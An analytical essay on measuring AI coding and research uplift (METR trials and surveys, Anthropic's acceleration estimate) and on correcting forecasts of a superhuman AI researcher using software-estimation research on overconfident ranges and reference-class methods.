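Becker and colleagues searched 143 hours of screen recordings, interviews and other records for causes of the slowdown. Of 20 possible explanations, they found evidence for five and against six, and could not decide about the other nine. Many of the likely causes were specific to people working on large, mature projects they knew well, and only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before. The tools have changed so much since then that the measured slowdown no longer applies. The programmers' misjudgment of the tools' effect matters more to a forecaster, though the evidence for it comes from 16 people using one generation of tools.

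### Why METR could not repeat it

METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) published the results and warned that they were an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI. The table lists these results with the earlier figures and gives the uplift for each.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Uplift |
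|---|---|---|
| Experts' predictions, 2025 | 38 to 39% shorter | 1.6x |
| Programmers' predictions, 2025 | 24% shorter | 1.3x |
| Programmers' beliefs afterwards | 20% shorter | 1.25x |
| Measured, February–June 2025 | 19% longer (2 to 39% longer) | 0.84x |
| Measured from August 2025, original programmers | 18% shorter (38% shorter to 9% longer) | 1.2x |
| Measured from August 2025, new programmers | 4% shorter (15% shorter to 9% longer) | 1.04x |

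The ranges are confidence intervals, and both of the later ones include zero. METR thought the real speedup was probably larger than these estimates, because the trial was missing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to join.

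Between 30 and 50% of the programmers surveyed said they were holding back some tasks. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to report the time spent on any one task, because they worked on something else while they waited.

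Withholding even one task from a trial can greatly change the measured uplift. Suppose a programmer has eight two-hour tasks that AI shortens by 4%, and a ninth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All nine take 36 hours by hand and about 17.4 with AI, an uplift of 2.1x. If the programmer leaves out the ninth task, the measured uplift is 1.04x.

The 2.1x figure may still overstate the uplift, because without AI the programmer might never have spent 20 hours on the ninth task. If that task was worth no more than an ordinary two-hour task, the programmer produced 18 hours' worth of work in 17.4 hours with AI. Measured by value, the uplift is again 1.04x.

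In May 2026, METR published a survey that asked about speed and value separately. The 349 respondents were engineers, researchers, academics, students, founders and managers. The median speedup they reported was 3x. Three questions about value gave medians between 1.4x and 2x, and two that should have had roughly the same answer did not.

METR staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see finished work from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also overrepresent enthusiasts.

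Survey respondents recalled an uplift in value of about 1.3x for March 2025. That is close to the speedup that programmers in the first trial believed they had that spring, and well above what METR measured. The two groups did different work, so this doesn't prove the survey answers wrong, but it would be unwise to treat the agreement between the two groups' beliefs as confirmation of either.

### Turning a speedup into a date

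These figures now affect forecasts directly. Lifland and colleagues published a simple uplift model in August 2026, alongside their more elaborate one. An uplift of 1x means no speedup, so the model tracks the excess over one and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. If *D* is the doubling time in months, the wait for an automated coder is

*D* × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)).

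Kokotajlo's median values were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20x. The excess over 1x then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table gives the result for different present uplifts, and for a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the forecasters derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff.

| Present uplift | Doublings needed | Wait if *D* is 5 months | Date, from August 2026 | Wait if *D* is 3.5 months |
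|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 | 23 months |
| 2x | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 | 15 months |
| 4x | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 | 9 months |

Kokotajlo treated 1.04x, the February result for new programmers, as roughly the lowest plausible value. That value would put the automated coder in 2030. The 0.84x from the first trial can't go into the formula, because its excess over 1x would be negative. Small errors matter most when uplift is low. For example, the difference between 1.04x and 1.2x moves the date by almost a year, though it is hardly noticeable in a working day.

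The choice of target uplift matters less. The group's full model puts the uplift of an automated coder at 32x in the median case, though the forecasters expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Using 32x instead of 20x delays the forecast date by three and a half months. This is an advantage of using uplift rather than time horizons, where the choice of threshold could move the date by years.

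The formula also assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of time. In the full model, doublings get shorter as automation approaches, which may be one reason Kokotajlo's own August forecast for the automated coder was November 2027, earlier than the formula's May 2028.

### Biases that stay the same and biases that grow

According to the surveys Lifland and colleagues used, coding uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The uplift above 1x therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because the last survey concerned Anthropic's Mythos model, which was ahead of the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the doubling time was longer.

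The forecasters expected Anthropic's staff to exaggerate their uplift. They argued that the doubling time could still be about right unless the exaggeration had grown a lot. To see why, suppose that staff report 4x when the truth is 2x. Their reported excess is 3 and the true excess is 1. If they have always overstated the excess threefold, the reported figures double as fast as the true ones. The forecaster gets *D* right and the date is too early by

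5 × log₂(3) ≈ 8 months.

Now suppose the exaggeration doubled over the past ten months, from a factor of 1.5 to 3. The true excess doubled twice in that time, but the reported excess doubled three times, so the forecaster calculates a doubling time of 3.3 months instead of five. The forecaster then predicts a wait of about nine months instead of 21. Of that 12-month error, eight months come from the present level of exaggeration and four from its growth.

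Reported speedups may become more exaggerated as AI improves. People will use it for more tasks that they would never have done by hand, which widens the gap between how much faster they work and how much more value they produce. People who have not written code by hand for a year may also forget how long it takes.

If the bias were instead a fixed amount, and people always reported about 0.4 too much, as in the first trial, a reported speedup of 4x would really be about 3.6x. That error in the present level would make the forecast date only a month too early. But subtracting 0.4 from the 1.25x at the start of the Anthropic series gives about 0.85x, which is a slowdown, so the series could not provide a doubling time.

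Anthropic's surveys were also not designed for this purpose. According to METR's survey report, those for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, while the one for Mythos was a Slack poll of 130 people. Some of the growth could therefore come from asking different people. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey Anthropic had cited in its February risk report had little value as evidence because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research wanted to know what question had produced the 4x figure and how long people had spent answering it.

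METR's own survey gives a slower rate. Respondents put their uplift in value at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, so the excess over 1x doubled about every seven months. At that pace, going from 2x to 20x would take about 29 months. Respondents expected only 2.5x by March 2027, though the trend in their answers would give 4.3x. The expert panel's forecasts of time horizons had been similarly cautious, and were too low.

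### Evidence from code and benchmarks

A forecaster can avoid self-reports by counting what a company produces. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models, and in all of them coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before and that the same job doesn't take more lines. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's conclusion. Demirer and colleagues found that lines of code grew far more than releases, so the assumption about the value of a line is hard to accept without checking.

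METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic measured results instead of activity. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. They estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

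*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of doing the analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

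The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that it rose to 1.9 once METR could include newer models for internal use. The additional models make it harder to believe that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed, which someone who saw only the public models could still have argued.

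METR thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, though it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. One Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation gives about 1.1 for the lowest estimate of 1.1, and about 2.5 for the highest estimate of 2.9.

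The 80% is a judgment rather than a measurement, and readers can't check how METR reached it. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, but not what the evidence was. Some of it was hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept secret. METR took no payment for the work. The wide range it gave also makes the estimate more believable. The team would not have been surprised by an overall rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one, and not all of its members agreed on a doubling.

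The assessment also shows that companies don't always overstate their speedups. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than 2x. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2x and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold. Ryan Greenblatt, whose longer doubling time Kokotajlo had partly followed, had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

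In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure for their own work, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. This could still be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra points out that 12x is close to the tenfold speedup in labor that a doubling seems to require. But Cotra also considers a much larger or smaller requirement plausible, so a poll result of 6x might have seemed consistent too.

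With a five-month doubling time, the formula gives four months until the automated coder if the present uplift is 12x, and 13 months if it is 4x. The polls are a poor reason to expect an automated coder by spring, because they asked about people's work as a whole, not only coding, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. The benchmark results are better evidence that AI research has sped up, and they led the AI Futures forecasters to move their dates for a superhuman AI researcher into 2027. But estimating the present coding uplift from them requires further assumptions about computing power and the rest of the research process.

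### Google DeepMind's different answer

A month before METR's assessment, Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for its newest model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

Even so, AI may have been helping Google's researchers considerably. Acceleration compares today's progress with the past, whereas uplift compares it with what people would achieve today without AI. Research tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas. If progress without AI would have fallen to 70% of its old rate, an uplift of 1.4x would bring it back to about the old rate, and the company would see no acceleration.

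Google's finding does not refute METR's findings about Anthropic either. The two companies may differ in how much they use AI for research. Google was also judging itself, in a report meant to show that it had its risks under control, whereas METR is an outside evaluator.

The date of the first automated coder depends most on the fastest company, because the definition concerns the leading AI company. But the company with the highest reported speedup also tends to be the one whose figure is most exaggerated, much as the lowest bidder tends to be the most optimistic contractor. Google's result and the 1.4 for all developers are therefore reasons to use a figure somewhat below Anthropic's, even in a forecast about Anthropic.

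In the running example, AI doubled the speed of half the work in the last stage, which cut that stage from 13 months to 9.75. If the true speedup on that half is 1.5x, the stage takes 10.8 months, and if it is 4x, the stage takes 8.1. This uncertainty about uplift changes the forecast by less than three months, because AI doesn't speed up the other half of the work. In the uplift formula, raising the uplift from 1.2x to 4x moves the date by 20 months.

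## Setting the range and correcting a forecast

If an error in one input can move a date by three months in one calculation and 20 months in another, a forecast needs a range as well as a date. Software estimators often give a range, as a minimum and a maximum effort, and researchers have checked how often the actual effort fell inside it.

### Ranges that were too narrow

In *Better Sure than Safe*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken (2004) asked 20 software professionals to estimate the effort for a project their company had finished but none of them knew. Each gave a most likely effort and a range that should contain the actual effort with 90% probability. The project had taken about 2,400 hours. If the ranges had been as reliable as the professionals thought, about 18 would have included that figure, but only two did.

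Part of the problem was that all 20 most likely estimates, which ran from 220 to 2,286 hours, were too low. When the same people discussed the project in teams of four, two of the five team ranges included the actual hours. The teams' ranges were no wider than the individual ones, but most were centered on higher estimates. The test covered only one project, so whatever made the work slow affected the accuracy of every estimate.

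Real projects gave similar results. Of more than 100 projects at six companies, only three had records of both the range and the actual effort for each activity, so most estimators had no way of learning how good their ranges were. In those three projects, the estimators meant to set ranges that the actual effort was very unlikely to fall outside, but it fell inside for only 21%, 33% and 44% of the activities. One of the projects would have needed ranges almost nine times as wide to cover the actual effort for 90% of its activities.

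Many people seem to ignore the stated confidence level when they set a range. In one study, four groups of students gave ranges, one group each at 50%, 75%, 90% and 99% confidence. If the possible outcomes follow a bell curve, a 99% range should be almost four times as wide as a 50% range. The median widths were nearly the same in all four groups, and the 50% group's was slightly the widest.

Narrow ranges also make a better impression. In another of the studies, 37 professionals compared two imaginary developers who both gave 90% ranges for the same five tasks. One gave narrow ranges, which were correct for three tasks, and the other gave wide ranges, which were correct for four. Thirty-five of the 37 preferred the one with narrow ranges. One software developer told the researchers that very wide ranges would look like "a total lack of competence".

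AI forecasters face the same pressure. In December 2025, Lifland's 80% interval for coding automation spanned almost 60 years, which is too wide to help a planner much. A three-year range would have looked more expert, but the group moved its dates by about that much in response to events in 2026.

### What made ranges more realistic

Practice helps forecasters set better ranges if they see the results quickly. In *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates*, Jørgensen and Moløkken describe an experiment in which 12 professionals gave 90% ranges for 30 tasks and learned the actual effort after each one. Their ranges contained the actual effort for 64% of the first ten tasks, 70% of the next ten and 81% of the last ten. Weather forecasters, who make many similar predictions and soon see the results, are among the few groups that avoid overconfidence. A superhuman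 AI researcher will arrive only once, so people forecasting it can only practice on nearer questions, such as next quarter's time horizons.

Estimators can recall past overruns and still set their maximum too low. Jørgensen and Moløkken asked 19 teams at a Norwegian company to estimate the same web project. Nine of the teams first wrote down how far the company's similar projects had overrun. On average, they thought that about a third of those projects had overrun by more than 50%. Yet they set their maximum only 46% above their most likely estimate, while the teams that had skipped the exercise set theirs 50% above. The exercise raised the minimum but not the maximum, which matters more to anyone worried about delay.

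Instead of asking for a 90% range, a manager may do better to set the range, say from half the estimate to twice the estimate, and ask how likely the result is to fall inside it. Jørgensen and colleagues report that this removed the overconfidence in one experiment. Mohanani and colleagues say that warnings rarely work against biases in general and that it is better to redesign the task. For an AI forecast, "How likely is it to arrive after 2030?" is therefore a better question than "What is the latest it could arrive?"

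### The cone of uncertainty

Some planners set the width of the range according to the project's stage. The best-known rule of thumb for this is the cone of uncertainty, which the software engineer Barry Boehm defined and Steve McConnell later popularized. According to Coding Horror's *The Mysterious Cone of Uncertainty*, estimates made when a project is only an idea can be four times too high or four times too low, so the top of the range is 16 times the bottom. The range narrows as the team decides what to build and how.

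NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory used narrower ranges. Once a project had its requirements, the range ran from half the estimate to twice it, a factor of 2 in each direction. The factor fell to 1.4 after preliminary design and to 1.05 after system testing.

These figures are closer to a minimum width than a typical one. Construx's *Software Development's Cone of Uncertainty* (2019) explains that the cone shows the errors of skilled estimators, and Coding Horror calls it a best case. The cone is also easy to misread, because its narrowing can give the impression that uncertainty will disappear on schedule. The book chapter *The Cone of Uncertainty* points out that the cone on a hurricane map instead widens toward the future.

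*Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty* (Little, 2006) tested the idea on projects at Landmark Graphics, a software company in Houston. The errors in estimated duration followed a lognormal distribution, and the range of uncertainty stayed nearly the same throughout the projects. All the data came from this one company, though they covered more than 100 projects, according to a summary of Little's talk *The Uncertainty Surrounding the Cone of Uncertainty*.

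A range for the whole project can narrow even if the team gets no better at estimating. Suppose a team can predict the remaining time only to within a factor of two. With an estimated 24 months to go, the project could take anywhere from 12 to 48 months. Twenty months later, with an estimated four months to go, the project will need another two to eight, for a total of 22 to 28 months. The range for the total has shrunk from 36 months to six.

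An AI forecast estimates the time remaining, so Little's result is a reason not to narrow the range, as a percentage of that time, just because the date is getting closer.

### Reference class forecasting

Kahneman and Tversky described a team writing a textbook for a new high school subject. Its members estimated they would finish in 18 months to three years. The leader then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how long other teams had taken from the same stage. Most of the teams the expert could think of had never finished, and the rest had taken five to nine years. The expert had already known this but had not thought to use it.

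Reference class forecasting is a way of making sure that someone does use it. Jørgensen and Sjøberg, in *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution*, describe a version for software. In slightly simplified form, the steps are:

1. Choose past cases whose estimates were about as uncertain as the new one. They don't have to involve the same kind of product.
2. Divide each actual result by its estimate.
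3. Put the ratios in order and pick the two that mark the range. With 100 cases, a 90% range runs roughly from the fifth lowest to the fifth highest.
4. Multiply the new estimate by those two ratios, and by the middle ratio to get a corrected median.
5. Depart from the result only for a specific reason, such as evidence that the estimators have since corrected their bias.

In their example, applying the past errors to an estimate of 100 hours gives a 90% range of 67 to 250 hours. The range extends further above the estimate than below it because the earlier estimates had mostly been too low.

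Jørgensen and Sjøberg compared this method with the judgment of 13 professionals. The professionals' own 90% ranges contained the actual result 68% of the time. Ranges calculated from their past errors contained it 82% of the time but were more than twice as wide. The comparison covered only five tasks per person. The article in IEEE Software also recommends setting ranges from past errors instead of by judgment.

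With few past cases, the range depends heavily on the worst one. Suppose ten comparable projects had ratios of actual to estimated time of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0 and 3.0. If the next project is like these, its ratio has an 82% (9 in 11) chance of falling between the lowest and the highest. A ten-month estimate then becomes a median forecast of 12.5 months, with a range of 7 to 30 months. Without the project that took three times its estimate, the range would end at 20 months.

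Neither software projects nor recent AI forecasts are clearly the right reference class for predicting when an automated AI researcher will arrive. Correcting for the software record moves the date later and for the AI record earlier, so it makes sense to calculate both corrections and give each a weight.

### A result with less than a 4% chance

A recent surprise tests AI forecasters' own ranges. The fastest version of the AI Futures Project's August 2026 model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. It also gave less than a 4% chance to a speedup as large as the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report in November.

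A rough calculation shows how much this miss should lower confidence in the model's ranges. On a bell curve, a result with a 4% chance of being exceeded is 1.75 standard deviations above the middle. If the curve should have been twice as wide, the chance was 19%, almost five times as high. Someone who had thought the ranges equally likely to be the right width or half as wide as they should have been would now be about 83% sure that they were too narrow.

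That judgment of the model is probably too harsh. Its ranges may have had the right width but the wrong center, like some of the estimates for the 2,400-hour project. The 1.7x could also be too high, since METR thought a wide range was plausible. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that computing power for experiments is a likely driver of the acceleration. Tadepalli at first largely confirmed METR's findings but became less comfortable with that position.

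The AI Futures Project's changing dates are a stronger reason for wide ranges. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Eleven months later, the forecasters expected a harder milestone to be reached in 2027. A range too narrow to include the forecast made a year later is probably also too narrow to include the actual date.

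### Correcting one forecast

One of Lifland and colleagues' simpler methods extends the recent trend in AI's research taste. It gives a date of July or September 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the model's settings. Suppose a forecaster takes September 2027, ten months after November 2026, as the median.

The forecaster also needs a range. Applying a factor of two in each direction, as in NASA's rule for a project that has its requirements, gives 5 to 20 months, which I treat as an 80% interval. This is not especially wide, since the group's methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, or about 3 to 19 months away.

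The table shows three ways in which the ten months could be wrong.

| Case | Multiplier | Median wait | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary overrun | 1.3 to 1.4 | 13 to 14 months | 45% |
| Heavy-tail overrun | 3 | 30 months | 15% |
| Forecasters are still too slow | 0.7 | 7 months | 40% |

The weights are my judgments, and no data set could supply them. I give the ordinary overrun less than half because the ten months come from extending a trend that already includes the usual delays. The overrun would apply if the last stretch is more like a software project than like the trend so far. I give the "too slow" case 40% because most recent AI forecasts erred in that direction. I don't give it more, because the forecasters have just moved their dates a long way and may have gone too far.

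In Flyvbjerg and colleagues' curve for schedules, about one in ten late projects took more than three times as long as planned. The heavy tail has a somewhat higher weight here, 15%, because their data left out cancelled projects and some lines of AI research will fail. An exactly right forecast has no separate case because ten months lies between the "too slow" case and the ordinary one.

To combine the cases, let each have a lognormal distribution with its own median and the same factor-of-two range. Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that the wait is over by *x* times its median. Using 13.5 months for the ordinary case, the chance that the milestone arrives within *t* months is

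0.45 × *F*(*t* / 13.5) + 0.15 × *F*(*t* / 30) + 0.40 × *F*(*t* / 7).

This equals 50% when *t* is about 11.4 months, which is the new median. By then the chance of arrival is 38% in the ordinary case, 4% in the heavy-tail case and 82% in the "too slow" case. The 80% interval runs from about 5 to 31 months, or from April 2027 to June 2029.

The weighted average of the three medians is 13.4 months, which is not the median of the combined forecast. The heavy-tail case raises the average more than it raises the combined median.

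The correction moves the median by only six weeks, from September to late October 2027, but it moves the top of the interval by 11 months. The next table shows how much these shifts depend on the weights, which are listed in the order ordinary, heavy tail, too slow.

| Weights | Median wait | 80% interval | Chance by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10 months | 5 to 20 months | 71% |
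| 45%, 15%, 40% | 11.4 months | 5 to 31 months | 59% |
| 60%, 25%, 15% (trusts the software record) | 14.7 months | 6 to 38 months | 45% |
| 25%, 5%, 70% (trusts the recent AI record) | 8.5 months | 4 to 21 months | 75% |
| 30%, 30%, 40% (doubles the heavy tail) | 12.7 months | 5 to 39 months | 53% |

People who disagree strongly about the weights would still have medians only about six months apart, but the late ends of their ranges would fall anywhere from August 2028 to early 2030. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which is close to the row for someone who trusts the software record, though that estimate didn't come from correcting for overruns.

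The late end of the range matters to anyone acting on the forecast. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback for a later date. A company or government using the 45%, 15%, 40% weights should be ready by spring 2027 and still have money and staff for the work in 2029.

### Forecasts that are further away

The same percentage overrun moves a distant date much further. An ordinary overrun of 30 to 40% added three to four months to the ten-month forecast. For someone whose median is 14 years away, in late 2040, it adds four to six years and moves the date to 2045 or 2046.

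Adding 30% to the time remaining moves a distant forecast by more years than a near one. It hardly changes the plans of a person who expects the milestone next year, but it can persuade a person who expects it in the 2040s to put off preparing for several years. The evidence for the correction is also weaker for the distant forecast. Most of the software projects in the surveys were much shorter than 14 years, and a median of 14 years is usually a guess about progress in general rather than a plan for a project. Recent forecasts of that kind have predicted dates that were too late.

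With the 45%, 15% and 40% weights, the median rises from 14 years to about 16, with an 80% interval of 6 to 44 years. The lower end of that interval, in 2033, matters more for planning than the two years added to the median.

A forecaster should also apply the correction only to the time that is left. Someone who predicted in November 2024 that a milestone would take three years has one year to go in November 2026. If the work is on schedule so far, a 30% correction adds about four months, not the 11 it would add to the full three years.

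### What the corrected date assumes

Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, and the correction does too. They are calling for a pause, so they hope the assumption proves false. A forecaster can account for a possible slowdown separately. If there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would rule out a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, the chance of one by then falls from 59% to 47%. This effect is as large as that of the whole correction for forecasting errors.

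Applying effort overruns to calendar time is another judgment. Schedule overruns are usually smaller, averaging 20 to 25% in the older surveys that Moløkken-Østvold reviewed and almost 70% in the worst of the large IT projects. With multipliers of 1.25 and 1.7 in place of 1.35 and 3, the median wait becomes 10.4 months and the top of the 80% interval drops from 31 months to 24. The software record then barely changes the median forecast.

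A forecaster could reasonably keep the larger multipliers anyway. The schedule figures come mostly from routine projects, and adding people may not help an AI company that is waiting for a long training run or a new idea. But nobody has measured how effort overruns in AI research turn into delays, so using the smaller multipliers is also reasonable.

The correction also assumes that the milestone stays the same. Reaching an easier milestone early would not show that the original forecast was too slow.

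### A checklist and a rule for updating

For a forecast of automated AI research, the checks come down to these:

- Write down the milestone, the date of the forecast, the median and an 80% interval.
- State what the forecast assumes about deliberate slowdowns, and estimate the chance of one separately.
- Find out how much of the wait comes from a measured trend and how much from a guess about unfinished work.
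- Ask how likely the milestone is to take more than twice the median wait. If the answer is below 10%, look for a reason.
- Multiply the remaining time by an ordinary overrun, a severe one and a factor below one. Give each a weight, and write down why.
- Try weights that someone who disagrees would choose, and see whether the decision changes.
- Write down what each case predicts for the next few months.

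The last item lets a forecaster update the forecast before the milestone arrives. METR's best time horizon was 27 hours in November 2026 and had been doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach about 86 hours in May 2027. It would instead reach about 140 hours if each doubling took 0.7 times as long, 64 hours with an ordinary overrun, and 40 hours with a threefold delay.

The AI Futures Project uses a similar method to compare events with the *AI 2027* scenario, but its result depends on how the predictions are averaged, so one figure should not settle the matter. In February 2026, averaging by type of prediction put progress at 58 to 66% of the scenario's pace, while averaging over individual predictions put it at 75% or 84%. Ten remaining months of the scenario would take about 17 months at 58% of its pace and about 12 at 84%.

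Updating means multiplying each case's weight by the probability of the observed result under that case, then rescaling the weights to total 100%. If METR reports a horizon of 130 hours in May, and the measurement is as uncertain as the one for Claude Opus 4.5 was, the weight of the "too slow" case rises from 40% to about 61%, the ordinary case falls to 35% and the heavy-tail case to 4%. I would still keep the heavy-tail case at about 10%, because a severe delay could come at the very end, after years of fast progress. Self-driving cars were in that position once they could handle most roads.

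The absence of the milestone is also evidence. If no other news arrives, by May 2027 the weights would be about 52% for the ordinary case, 18% for the heavy tail and 30% for the "too slow" case, and the median remaining wait would be seven and a half months. By November 2027 the weights would be 56%, 30% and 14%, and the median remaining wait would be almost eight months. The forecast date would have moved from October 2027 to July 2028 through updating alone. A forecast date can therefore keep receding because long delays are possible and the forecaster is updating honestly, as well as because of the planning fallacy.

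Kokotajlo and colleagues plan to update their forecasts every quarter, which is sensible. A forecaster should also update immediately after any result the forecast had given less than a 10% chance. After such a surprise, it is a good idea to widen the range as well as move the median, since the forecast was probably too confident about both.
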